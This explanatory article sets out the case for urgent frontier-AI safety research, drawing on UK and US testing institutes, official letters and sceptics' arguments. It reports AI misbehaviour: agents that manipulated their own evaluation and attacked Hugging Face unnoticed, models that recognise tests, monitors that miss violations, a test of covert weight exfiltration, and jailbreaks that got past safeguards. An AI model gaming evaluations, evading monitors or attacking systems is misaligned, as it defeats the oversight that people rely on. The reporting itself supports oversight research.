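# Why governments call for urgent safety research before the next AI models arrive, and how much risk those models pose

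## What is a next-generation AI model, and what does safety science study?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write text, produce computer code, answer scientific questions and operate software, whereas older AI programs mostly did a single job, such as playing Go. A next-generation model is a successor expected to be clearly more capable. Since 2023 officials, first in Britain and then in other countries, have argued that safety research on these successors must happen before they arrive. Sceptics reply that the danger is speculative or exaggerated, or that focusing on it distracts from other problems.

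The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper of October 2023, applied the term "frontier AI" to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In 2023 that meant systems such as GPT-4, made by the American company OpenAI. Because the definition depends on the most advanced models of the day, a model can stop qualifying when others surpass it.

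### How developers make a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number for its strength. An algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights during training by adjusting them after each mistake so that the next attempt is slightly better.

The first stage is pre-training. The UK government's discussion paper describes pre-training a language model as a guessing exercise over millions or billions of documents, in which the model predicts the next word, randomly at first, and improves with correction. By the end, it predicts the next word of an arbitrary document much better than a person can. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026),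 a survey of the evidence by independent experts with advisers from more than 30 countries. The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Pre-training produces a "base model", which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet a good assistant. Post-training makes it one. Developers may fine-tune the model by training it further on a chosen set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, receives a score, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well. The score can come from people's preferences between answers or, where an answer is plainly right or wrong, from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes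 its tests.

Finally, the developer builds a product around the model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. The distinction matters for safety testing because the same model can do more in one system than in another.

### What makes a successor more capable

No agreed amount of progress defines a new generation of AI models. A model's name is a poor guide to how much it improves on the last one. Developers have at least four ways to produce a more capable successor.

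One way to improve a model is to use more training compute. According to the UK government's paper, the compute used to train AI systems grew by a factor of 55 million over the decade before 2023. How much extra compute improves particular abilities is a separate, harder question. Another way is to train more efficiently. The same paper cited research suggesting that, each year, better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for a given level of performance. On that estimate, a training run repeated two years later with the same compute would match the performance that earlier required about four times as much, but the raw FLOP count would be unchanged.

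The third way is to use more computation when someone runs the model, rather than during training. "Reasoning systems" write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and defended the answer. A reasoning system checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each clue, then chose the coffee bean. Developers train models to reason well, so this way overlaps with the second, but a user can also get a better answer from an unchanged model by letting it run longer.

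Lastly, programmers can give a model tools without changing its weights. They surround it with software, known as scaffolding, that lets it plan, keep notes, browse the web and run programs. This turns the model into an "agent" that can take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. The UK government's paper pointed out that such additions cost little compared with pre-training, so many people besides the original developer can make them.

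In practice the four are mixed. Bengio and colleagues judge that the gains of 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, although larger training runs still helped. This makes it harder to finish safety work "before the next model", because a model that testers examined in spring may be able to do more by autumn with better scaffolding, even without a new release.

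Release dates still give a rough idea of how quickly new models arrive. Google's numbering is the most regular. Gemini 1 appeared in December 2023, Gemini 2 in December 2024 and Gemini 3 in November 2025, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026. The intervals were twelve, eleven and ten months, with intermediate versions in between. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5 (August 2025), but counting only whole version numbers would miss o1, its first reasoning system, which came out in late 2024 and brought a large jump in mathematics. Smaller steps arrive all the time, from more and more places. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page of an American testing body described below.

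So a research programme that takes two years will probably see more than one generation go by, on almost any reading of the word.

### The harms that officials have in mind

When the UK government founded its AI testing institute, it set out three kinds of risk in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). They differ mainly in where the harm starts.

Misuse occurs when someone uses a model to do deliberate harm more effectively. The paper's examples were disinformation, sophisticated cyber attacks and help with chemical weapons. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. The relevant abilities include deceiving its operators, copying itself to other computers and adapting when somebody tries to intervene. Harm to society can come from millions of ordinary uses, even when nobody intends harm and people remain in control of the system. It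 can result from biased advice, convincing falsehoods that erode trust in public information, or people's growing dependence on systems that sometimes fail.

Other bodies group the risks a little differently. Bengio and colleagues divide them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they count loss of control as a malfunction, alongside everyday unreliability such as invented facts and faulty code. The British AI Security Institute now works on six areas, listed in its *Our Research Agenda*. Cyber misuse, dual-use science (research with both beneficial and harmful applications) and criminal misuse belong to the first family, autonomous systems to the second, and societal resilience and human influence mostly to the third. The families can overlap. For example, if a criminal sets an agent loose and then cannot stop it, the case involves both misuse and loss of control.

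The evidence is also stronger for some families than for others, and a single figure for "AI risk" would hide these differences. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyber operations. They judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control, but developers have since disclosed cases of agents acting in ways nobody wanted, so that judgement needs checking against newer evidence.

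### What safety science measures

Safety science is the work of measuring what AI models can do and tend to do, and developing ways to keep them safe. Much of it involves evaluations, safeguards and uplift studies.

An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards, and it works much like a car crash test. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how American government researchers seat dummies in cars, run the cars into walls and measure what happens to the dummies. An AI evaluation likewise creates a dangerous situation under controlled conditions. For instance, the AI Security Institute has built a test of whether a model can secretly copy out a set of weights while it carries out a legitimate task and a second model watches for signs of theft. This tests the model's ability. Testing whether it tends to do such things unprompted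 requires a different approach, because a behaviour that appears once in ten thousand runs will probably not show up in a hundred.

Unlike a car, which behaves the same in the laboratory as on the road, some models can distinguish a test from real use and may act differently in each. This "evaluation awareness" can make a model look safer or less able than it is. Weak testing methods can have the same effect, because poorly worded questions get poor answers. Tests can also overstate a model's ability. Bengio and colleagues observe that models often do better on tidy examination questions than on messy real work. Test scores may therefore understate or overstate the danger, and evaluators have to determine case by case which error is larger.

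A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking dangerous actions. Developers filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for signs of abuse, and train models to refuse certain requests. Child-resistant medicine caps are tested to see whether they keep children out and whether adults can still open them. The AI Security Institute takes a similar approach to AI safeguards. Its specialists try to break through them, and it also plans to measure the burden on legitimate users. Bengio and colleagues report that breaking through has become harder, though users can still sometimes succeed by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces.

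An uplift study measures how much better people do a harmful task with an AI model than with other tools. Suppose that 100 people with no experience of bicycle repair try to fix a bicycle's gears. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use an AI model. If 20 of the first 50 succeed and 30 of the second 50 do, the success rates are 40% and 60%, and the uplift is 20 percentage points. The AI Security Institute plans such comparisons for cyber tasks, with unskilled participants who have either an AI model or only the internet. The comparison group is necessary because a model may answer every question about a dangerous subject correctly and still give no uplift, if a search engine would have helped just as much.

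These studies measure different things, but people often quote their results as if they were interchangeable. A model's expert-level score on an evaluation is weak evidence that a beginner could use that expertise. High uplift from a model with its safeguards switched off does not show how much uplift the public could get. None of these studies measures how many people would attempt the harm.

### Who does the testing

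Most evaluations of the leading models take place inside the companies that make them. Two government bodies provide an outside check.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It runs evaluations, studies safeguards and funds outside research, but does not license anything. The UK government's founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator", that it will not declare any system "safe", and that it takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. AISI can tell a company and ministers what it found, but it cannot keep a model off the market as a medicines regulator can with a drug. It also depends on the companies' consent, because it receives models before deployment under voluntary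 agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In that October 2026 article, Britain's AI minister Kanishka Narayan counts Gemini 4 Argon among the "latest generation" that AISI was then evaluating.

The American counterpart has changed its name more often. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order. In June 2025, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported. Since autumn 2026, its official name has used "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI", abbreviated as CAISSI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that an executive order told federal agencies to use the new term for the technologies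 that the law already defined as artificial intelligence.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and also works by voluntary agreement. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The tests can take place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). CAISI's remit is narrower than AISI's. NIST directs it towards "demonstrable risks" and names cyber security, biological security and chemical weapons, which all fall mainly within the misuse family.

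### Three questions that the debate often merges

People who argue about the next generation of models tend to treat three separate questions as one: how capable the next model will be, how much harm that capability would cause, and whether research done now would reduce the harm.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. On biological weapons, for example, one person may be confident that the next model will give better laboratory advice than the present one, but doubt that many more attacks would follow, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Bengio and colleagues say that it remains difficult to assess how much such material barriers still hold people back. Another person may accept both the capability and the danger but expect little from research, because users can remove the safeguards from any model whose weights are public. Both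 would count as sceptics, but they doubt different things, so different evidence would change their minds.

The expected benefit of early research is roughly the chance that the capability arrives, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that research now would prevent and later research would not. If any of these factors is close to zero, so is the benefit. Fast progress on tests is therefore not enough to show that research is urgent, because it is evidence only about the first factor. Sceptics often point out that no catastrophe has happened yet, but this is evidence mostly about the second factor, and only for the models that people have used so far.

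Research can also show that a feared danger is small, which would spare developers and users some needless restrictions. The product leaves out this benefit. Someone can therefore think the risks are overstated and still consistently want them measured. The UK government took a similar position in a 2023 paper. It acknowledged that some experts considered some of the risks overstated, and concluded from the uncertainty that more research was necessary. Whether that research had to be urgent is a separate question, which depends on the third factor.

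## What have officials said about the models to come?

When British officials first made the case for urgent research, they attached a date to it. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the government research team that became AISI, published its second progress report on 30 October 2023, two days before the first international summit on AI safety opened at Bletchley Park. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, expected a few companies to finish training new models in the first half of 2024, and thought these could bring "another significant jump in capabilities beyond state-of-the-art in 2023". (OpenAI's o1, with its large jump in mathematics, came a few months after that window.)

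Hogarth expected companies to finish training the models but was less sure of the result. He wrote that the models could be much more capable and that greater capability may add to the risks. In his two hypothetical examples, a system approaching expert skill at writing software could increase cyber threats, and one that became better at biology could increase biological threats. He concluded that independent testers should assess new models before and after release, and that countries should coordinate "before new - more capable - systems are developed and deployed".

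The urgency came partly from how little the state could do at the time. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI, who had three years of experience. By October, when the Taskforce was 18 weeks old, its team had 150 years of experience between them, and several large companies had promised early access to their models. The government had only a few months to learn how to test the models of early 2024.

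### Where the case came from

The warning reached ministers largely through the companies. The British institute grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. The companies were better placed than anyone to know this, but they also had products to sell, which is one reason ministers wanted their own evidence.

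In a speech on 26 October 2023, Sunak said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most unlikely but extreme case, humanity could lose control of it completely. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet. His main argument for a state institute was that only the developers tested their models for safety, even though they were competing with one another and did not fully understand what the models might become able to do. He announced the institute but declined to rush into regulation, because he did not think governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand.

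A week later, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and were particularly worried about cyber security and biotechnology. They also agreed that people did not fully understand the models' capabilities, which made them hard to predict. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks but made no commitment to stop or delay any model.

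AISI's founding paper, which the UK government published the same month, gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances. This aim is narrower than preventing harm, because the institute could fulfil it by accurately warning ministers about a dangerous model, even if nobody acted on the warning and harm followed. The aim explains why timing mattered so much to officials, since a warning is most useful before people start using the model.

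The paper also gave reasons why the state should do the testing. Developers did their own safety research, but they followed no common standard, and outsiders could not verify their evaluation results. Some tests also required secret knowledge that governments do not share with technology companies. A tester must know how a weapon works to judge whether a model's advice on making it is any good.

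The paper acknowledged that the existence of the more extreme risks was "contentious and polarising", and proposed that the institute move the discussion from speculation towards experiment. It mentioned a model's ability to help create more powerful systems in one sentence, as a possible subject for evaluations of loss of control. Three years later, that ability was the main subject of AISI's letter to the prime minister.

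### From possible harms to present ones

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 inherited the institute, and in February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it. In his *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that its scientists did not look into freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. This remit was narrower than the one announced at the launch in November 2023, when the institute was to explore every risk from bias and misinformation to complete loss of control, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

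Even after the institute's name changed to include the word "security", Kyle kept AI systems escaping control on the list of concerns, next to cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. In a letter to Parliament about the institute, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He admitted that nobody yet knew the full extent of the risks.

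His tone was also more cheerful than Sunak's. He rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and argued that growth depended on security, because businesses would only adopt AI they could trust. Yet he said that state-sponsored hackers were already writing malicious code with AI, and that criminals had stolen $25 million by imitating bank officials on a live video call. These cases show that people misuse existing AI, but they are weaker evidence about future models, since a convincing fake face does not require a frontier model.

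AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave measurements that bear more directly on future models. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, success on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction was doubling about every eight months. Narayan, the AI minister, said that the government was building the capability to understand these systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". Hogarth had made a similar point in 2023, but there were now two more years of test results to support it.

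In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. That month two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), wrote to business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals. They said a new generation of models was becoming capable of work that used to need rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses.

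The same shift gave advocates of regulation a new argument. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, by the commentator Ritchie, argues that the case for those rules relied heavily on hypothetical future abilities, which he thinks have now arrived. One can accept his account of what changed without supporting the law he wants.

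AISI still depended on the companies for access to models before release. In June a minister told the House of Lords that it had been among a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. By September, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. When asked about this in the Commons, Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also help to keep the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. His officials pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

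### AISI's letter of 29 November 2026

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter on 29 November 2026, and Downing Street published it the next day. The *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is the fullest recent version of the official case and focuses mainly on how companies will make the next models.

AI companies increasingly use their current models to build the next ones. The directors wrote that, as a result, the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Recursive self-improvement would mean that an AI system builds a more capable one, which then builds the next, with little or no human work. The directors thought that using AI in AI research could speed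 up progress considerably as early as 2027, according to a summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia. They drew on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. Anthropic, for example, reported that its Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of its research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.

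The danger they describe can begin when AI research is only partly automated, as it already is. If models write more code and run more experiments than the staff can check, the company has to give some of the checking to other AI models. Any fault those models miss can pass into the next generation, which the company may then use for research and checking.

The letter includes figures on how limited the checking has become. The German commentary site ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) lists several, alongside sharper political conclusions of its own. About 30,000 AI agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. By the site's account, an automated monitor flags about 100,000 records of their activity, and people look at about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. The company therefore relies on software to decide what a person sees, though the ratio alone does not show that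 anything important was missed, because most alarms could be trivial.

AISI also tested how well one model can supervise another. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current model, missed 19% of known rule violations when it monitored a different model. It missed 51% when the testers also showed it the other model's written reasoning, which one would expect to help. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified, but the two percentages are not enough to establish that. Separately, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was in a test in 85% of test runs, although the testers had tried to disguise this. Good behaviour in such tests is much less reassuring when the model recognises them this often.

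The letter also discusses what outsiders can see. Companies now use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A government that tests models shortly before launch can therefore learn about an important ability late or not at all. Developers also set their own limits on acceptable risk, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to them.

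De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". This leaves open the possibility that the techniques will work.

The directors were careful about their overall conclusion too. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially significant harm. They did not know when development would speed up or by how much. According to Inc. Russia's summary, they named several things that could slow it:

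- Computing power may run short. A model that designs experiments ten times faster still has to wait for chips to run them on.
- Developers may lack new training data.
- Models may remain unable to interpret ambiguous results without help, and much of research consists of deciding what a messy result means.

They also acknowledged that many of their statistics came from the developers' internal estimates. For example, "the share of work that Claude leads" depends on the company's own definition of leading. So the letter's evidence on automation is only partly independent of the firms that AISI was set up to check, much as Sunak's first information was.

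Their immediate proposal was modest for such a warning. In the following weeks, AISI would publish draft voluntary standards for industry on monitoring frontier models, openness about automated research, and managing risk.

### What Burnham told MPs

Burnham gave evidence on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He read out the directors' conclusion, including the part about their uncertainty, and said the position was not "all doom". He also said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point.

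His office's press release about the session, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, kept the tipping point but left out the words "highly uncertain". It also added that frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". The release therefore gave a firmer forecast than AISI had. In December, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, also made a firmer claim than the directors had. They had written that recursive self-improvement was closer, but that they were unsure. She spoke of it as imminent, according to Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia jelentette veszély valós* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper report.

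Burnham also pointed to an attack the previous week that had forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline. He said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attackers, but the investigation was still under way, and Downing Street based the suspicion on the attack's speed and nature. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The increase could mean that attackers are using AI more or that victims and investigators have become better at noticing it.

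His policy was mainly international. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would have four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in;
- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
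- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long. Based on the evidence in the letter, companies may release more than one new generation of models before then.

Metreweli asked for independent evaluators to have access to AI updates before their release, and for cyber defence to take priority whenever a model has a serious ability to attack. She also said that Britain should work with China on this, although Beijing is itself a security risk, because a model released in any country can endanger all the others.

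### How far other governments agree

The American position has changed more than the British one. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, which ended that legal duty. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still called for research into how AI models work inside and how to control them, and for government tests of frontier models for national-security risks. But the plan put much more emphasis on winning the race to develop AI, and some senior officials regard the broader worry about losing control as premature.

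The US government has since moved closer to testing models before release. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, a Federation of American Scientists web page, describes an executive order under which national-security agencies build a secret benchmark for cyber abilities. If a participating developer's model passes the threshold, the government can ask for access to it for up to 30 days before the developer first releases it to others. The order covers only cyber risks, but on those, American officials have reached much the same practical conclusion as Hogarth did in 2023, that the state should examine a dangerous model before it spreads.

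Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that AI would soon approach human reasoning. When the EU negotiated its current budget, she said, officials had expected this around 2050, and now they expected it the next year. She was arguing for a more flexible budget, so her remark shows that the top of the Commission expected fast progress, but it has little bearing on safety research. In September 2026, a group of heads of state addressed control directly in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*.

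Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore all have bodies similar to AISI, The Indian Express reported. After AISI tested Mythos, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). An institute is good evidence that a government wants to know what the models can do, but weaker evidence that it expects disaster. The institutes also do not show that governments agree independently, because many of these bodies followed the British example.

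### The argument, step by step

No single official document sets out the whole argument in order. Put together from the statements since 2023, it goes roughly like this:

1. The capabilities of frontier models are rising fast, and will go on rising for at least the next generation or so.
2. Some of the abilities that models have or may soon gain are dangerous, because people could use them to do serious harm or because they make a system harder to control.
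3. A dangerous ability may arrive before governments know about it.
4. Safeguards, and the tests that show whether they work, take longer to develop than new models do.
5. Companies should not be the only judges of their own products.
6. Therefore the state should do or fund safety research now, before the next models arrive.

The first four claims are empirical, so evidence could support or undermine them. The fifth is mostly a judgement about accountability, though it depends on facts about commercial pressure and who can verify a test. The last is the conclusion.

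The evidence for fast progress has improved since 2023. Hogarth was then describing what he expected of models still in training. By late 2025 AISI had found in its tests that the length of some cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 newer models had cut the doubling time to less than five months, as ITPro reports. Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year, and doubling every five months multiplies it by more than five. These trends come from tests in one field and do not prove that the next model will follow them.

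What officials say about dangerous abilities has changed most. In 2023 they wrote that a model with expert skill in software could increase the cyber threat. In 2026 ministers wrote to companies about models that were already acquiring such skill. On loss of control, the founding paper could report only that some experts were concerned. AISI's letter could cite an incident from July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated to manipulate their own evaluation and some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. The incident is strong evidence that agents can act against their operators' wishes and go unnoticed for several days, but it does not show that people would be permanently unable to stop them.

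Officials now have a second reason to worry that AI models have abilities governments don't know about. In 2023 they feared that nobody, including the developer, could predict what a new model would do. The Taskforce listed "unpredictable progress" as a risk alongside misuse and loss of control. The letter adds a simpler problem, that a company may have been using a model for months before any official hears of it. Better forecasting would help with the first problem but do almost nothing for the second, which calls for access or disclosure.

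The evidence that safeguards lag behind models is mixed. The founding paper stated that "our ability to develop powerful systems outpaces our ability to make them safe". Since then, safeguards against dangerous requests have become much stronger. AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. By the end of 2025 they needed several hours with a newer model, roughly a 40-fold improvement, though they still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The letter is mainly about another kind of safeguard, the supervision of AI agents, which is difficult because of the volume involved. In one setting, the supervising model missed half of the violations. The claim that safeguards take longer than models therefore fits the supervision of agents better than refusals of dangerous requests.

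Officials' judgement about AI companies has changed least. Sunak still says that they cannot mark their own homework, and the founding paper's reasons for independent tests largely still apply. However, AISI can now examine some models before release, when the companies let it.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion follows only if research done now will still be useful for models that do not yet exist, and if the state can do that research well enough to matter. Officials have put much less effort into defending these two assumptions than into describing the danger. The founding paper did acknowledge that evaluations may have fundamental limits, and gave this as the reason for planning research into safer systems as well as tests.

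If automated AI research speeds up companies' work on their next models, there will be less time for safety research before each release. Delay would then do more harm, but a long government project would also be more likely to deliver its results too late. The directors' proposed standards for monitoring and disclosure suit this situation better than a long research programme would, because companies could apply them to whatever model they are running at the time.

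The argument also does not settle what a government should do with the results. Sunak used it to justify doing research instead of regulating early, while Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules on the same companies. The AISI directors, who had more evidence of danger than either, proposed voluntary standards.

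## Why do sceptics call the concern premature?

People who call the official case premature disagree about how capable AI is or can become. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubt that today's kind of model can ever reach human-level intelligence. By contrast, some politicians in Washington see AI as a decisive technology and fear that safety rules would hand China the lead. The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan has suggested that something like human-level intelligence may already have arrived, yet in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, he put the danger of AI wiping out humanity on a level with aliens landing tomorrow.

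A model that could do a scientist's whole job would therefore be very bad news for Marcus's view and would hardly affect Kaplan's.

### Are language models a dead end?

Language models learn from text, which leaves out most of what a small child learns by looking at things and dropping them. LeCun argues that a system trained this way has no reliable internal picture of the world, so it cannot foresee the results of its actions or really plan. He expects human-level intelligence to need a different design.

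He also makes part of the argument with arithmetic. If each word a model writes has a small, independent chance e of sending the answer off track for good, an answer of n words is right with probability (1 − e)^n. When e is 1%, an answer of 100 words is right about 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 words is right about once in 23,000 attempts.

The formula is correct, but it assumes errors are permanent. A model that can run its own code, see a test fail and try again will recover from many of its mistakes, and reasoning systems often go back and correct earlier steps. The relevant error rate therefore counts only the mistakes the model never catches, and it can be far lower than the rate at which the model makes them.

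Marcus makes the related argument that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training examples and fail unpredictably on others. He sees invented facts as a symptom of this, and would combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

The sceptics' case looked stronger in 2023. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who takes the dangers of AI very seriously, told a parliamentary inquiry that large language models were "not on the direct path" to superintelligence, though they were part of what it would require. He said other parts were missing, including the ability to make and carry out long-term plans (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models and generative AI*, 2024). The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated their work and got round obstacles, which is at least some of what Russell found lacking.

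Some sceptics dispute the evidence behind forecasts of rapid AI progress. In November 2025, 73 scientists from Europe, Britain and North America asked European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to withdraw her remark that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). After a long effort to get the Commission to disclose its sources, they had learned that she relied on Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. In their letter, which the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces, they called these executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They asked her to examine such claims diligently and look for impartial evidence, RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw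 AI comment* reported.

The signatories' complaint was fair, because a forecast for 2026 by three people who sell the product is poor evidence even if it comes true. It is hard to judge whether it did, because "approach human reasoning" is too vague. But the signatories' own standard, evidence and formal proof, now partly favours von der Leyen. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* reported in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question that mathematicians had worked on for about 90 years. Other people can check a proof, unlike a chief executive's prediction.

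That month, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, asked the society to treat AI as an emergency. Almost 200 researchers eventually signed the request. They wrote that progress in their own field had persuaded them that warnings of extinction "must not be dismissed as 'hype'".

Yet in June another group of mathematicians had issued a declaration against hype. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters, they objected that companies "misleadingly use specific mathematical tasks as metrics for the general reasoning capacities" of their models. The Royal Society letter makes a similar inference. Its signatories concluded from the models' strength in mathematics that they were "highly likely" to be about as strong in cyber security and in developing biological and chemical agents. Direct tests support the conclusion about cyber security, so the inference is hardly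 needed there. It is weaker for biology, because developing biological agents requires laboratory work and proving theorems does not.

LeCun's and Marcus's view would be much weaker if a system built around a language model learned an unfamiliar job by practice and finished a project of several weeks without anyone correcting it. Even if they are right, their argument weakens the official case less than it may seem, because a model can find a hole in a bank's software without matching a person's general intelligence.

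### What "normal technology" means

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They reject the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent, but they do not rest their case on what models are unable to do. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

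Their argument depends on the difference between inventing something and using it. Researchers can improve a method within months. Companies then need longer to turn it into reliable products, and their customers need longer still to change how they work. Factory owners could buy electric motors decades before they gained much from them, because the large gains came only when they rebuilt their factories around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially in places such as hospitals, where mistakes can cause serious harm and somebody has to show that the system works.

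On this view, most of the harm AI can do depends on what people allow it to do, so slow adoption gives them time to find faults. They can also use familiar engineering methods, such as giving a system only the permissions it needs, monitoring it, and making sure it fails safely. The two authors would put many of the defences against misuse outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, but the recipient's email filter may have a better chance.

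These arguments are compatible with safety research. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay that disputes their thesis, these sceptics advise governments to make reducing uncertainty a main aim and to prepare society to withstand and recover from damage. They oppose drastic measures that would make sense only if superintelligence were hard to control, because such measures could make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. A review in the legal journal Jotwell adds that their argument does not count against laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

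Readers have often mistaken the thesis that AI is a normal technology for a prediction that AI progress will be slow. After GPT-5 disappointed many people, Narayanan and Kapoor warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that anyone this had nudged towards their view might not have understood it. By the same logic, a very strong model would not refute their view unless people adopted the model quickly or it did harm without being adopted.

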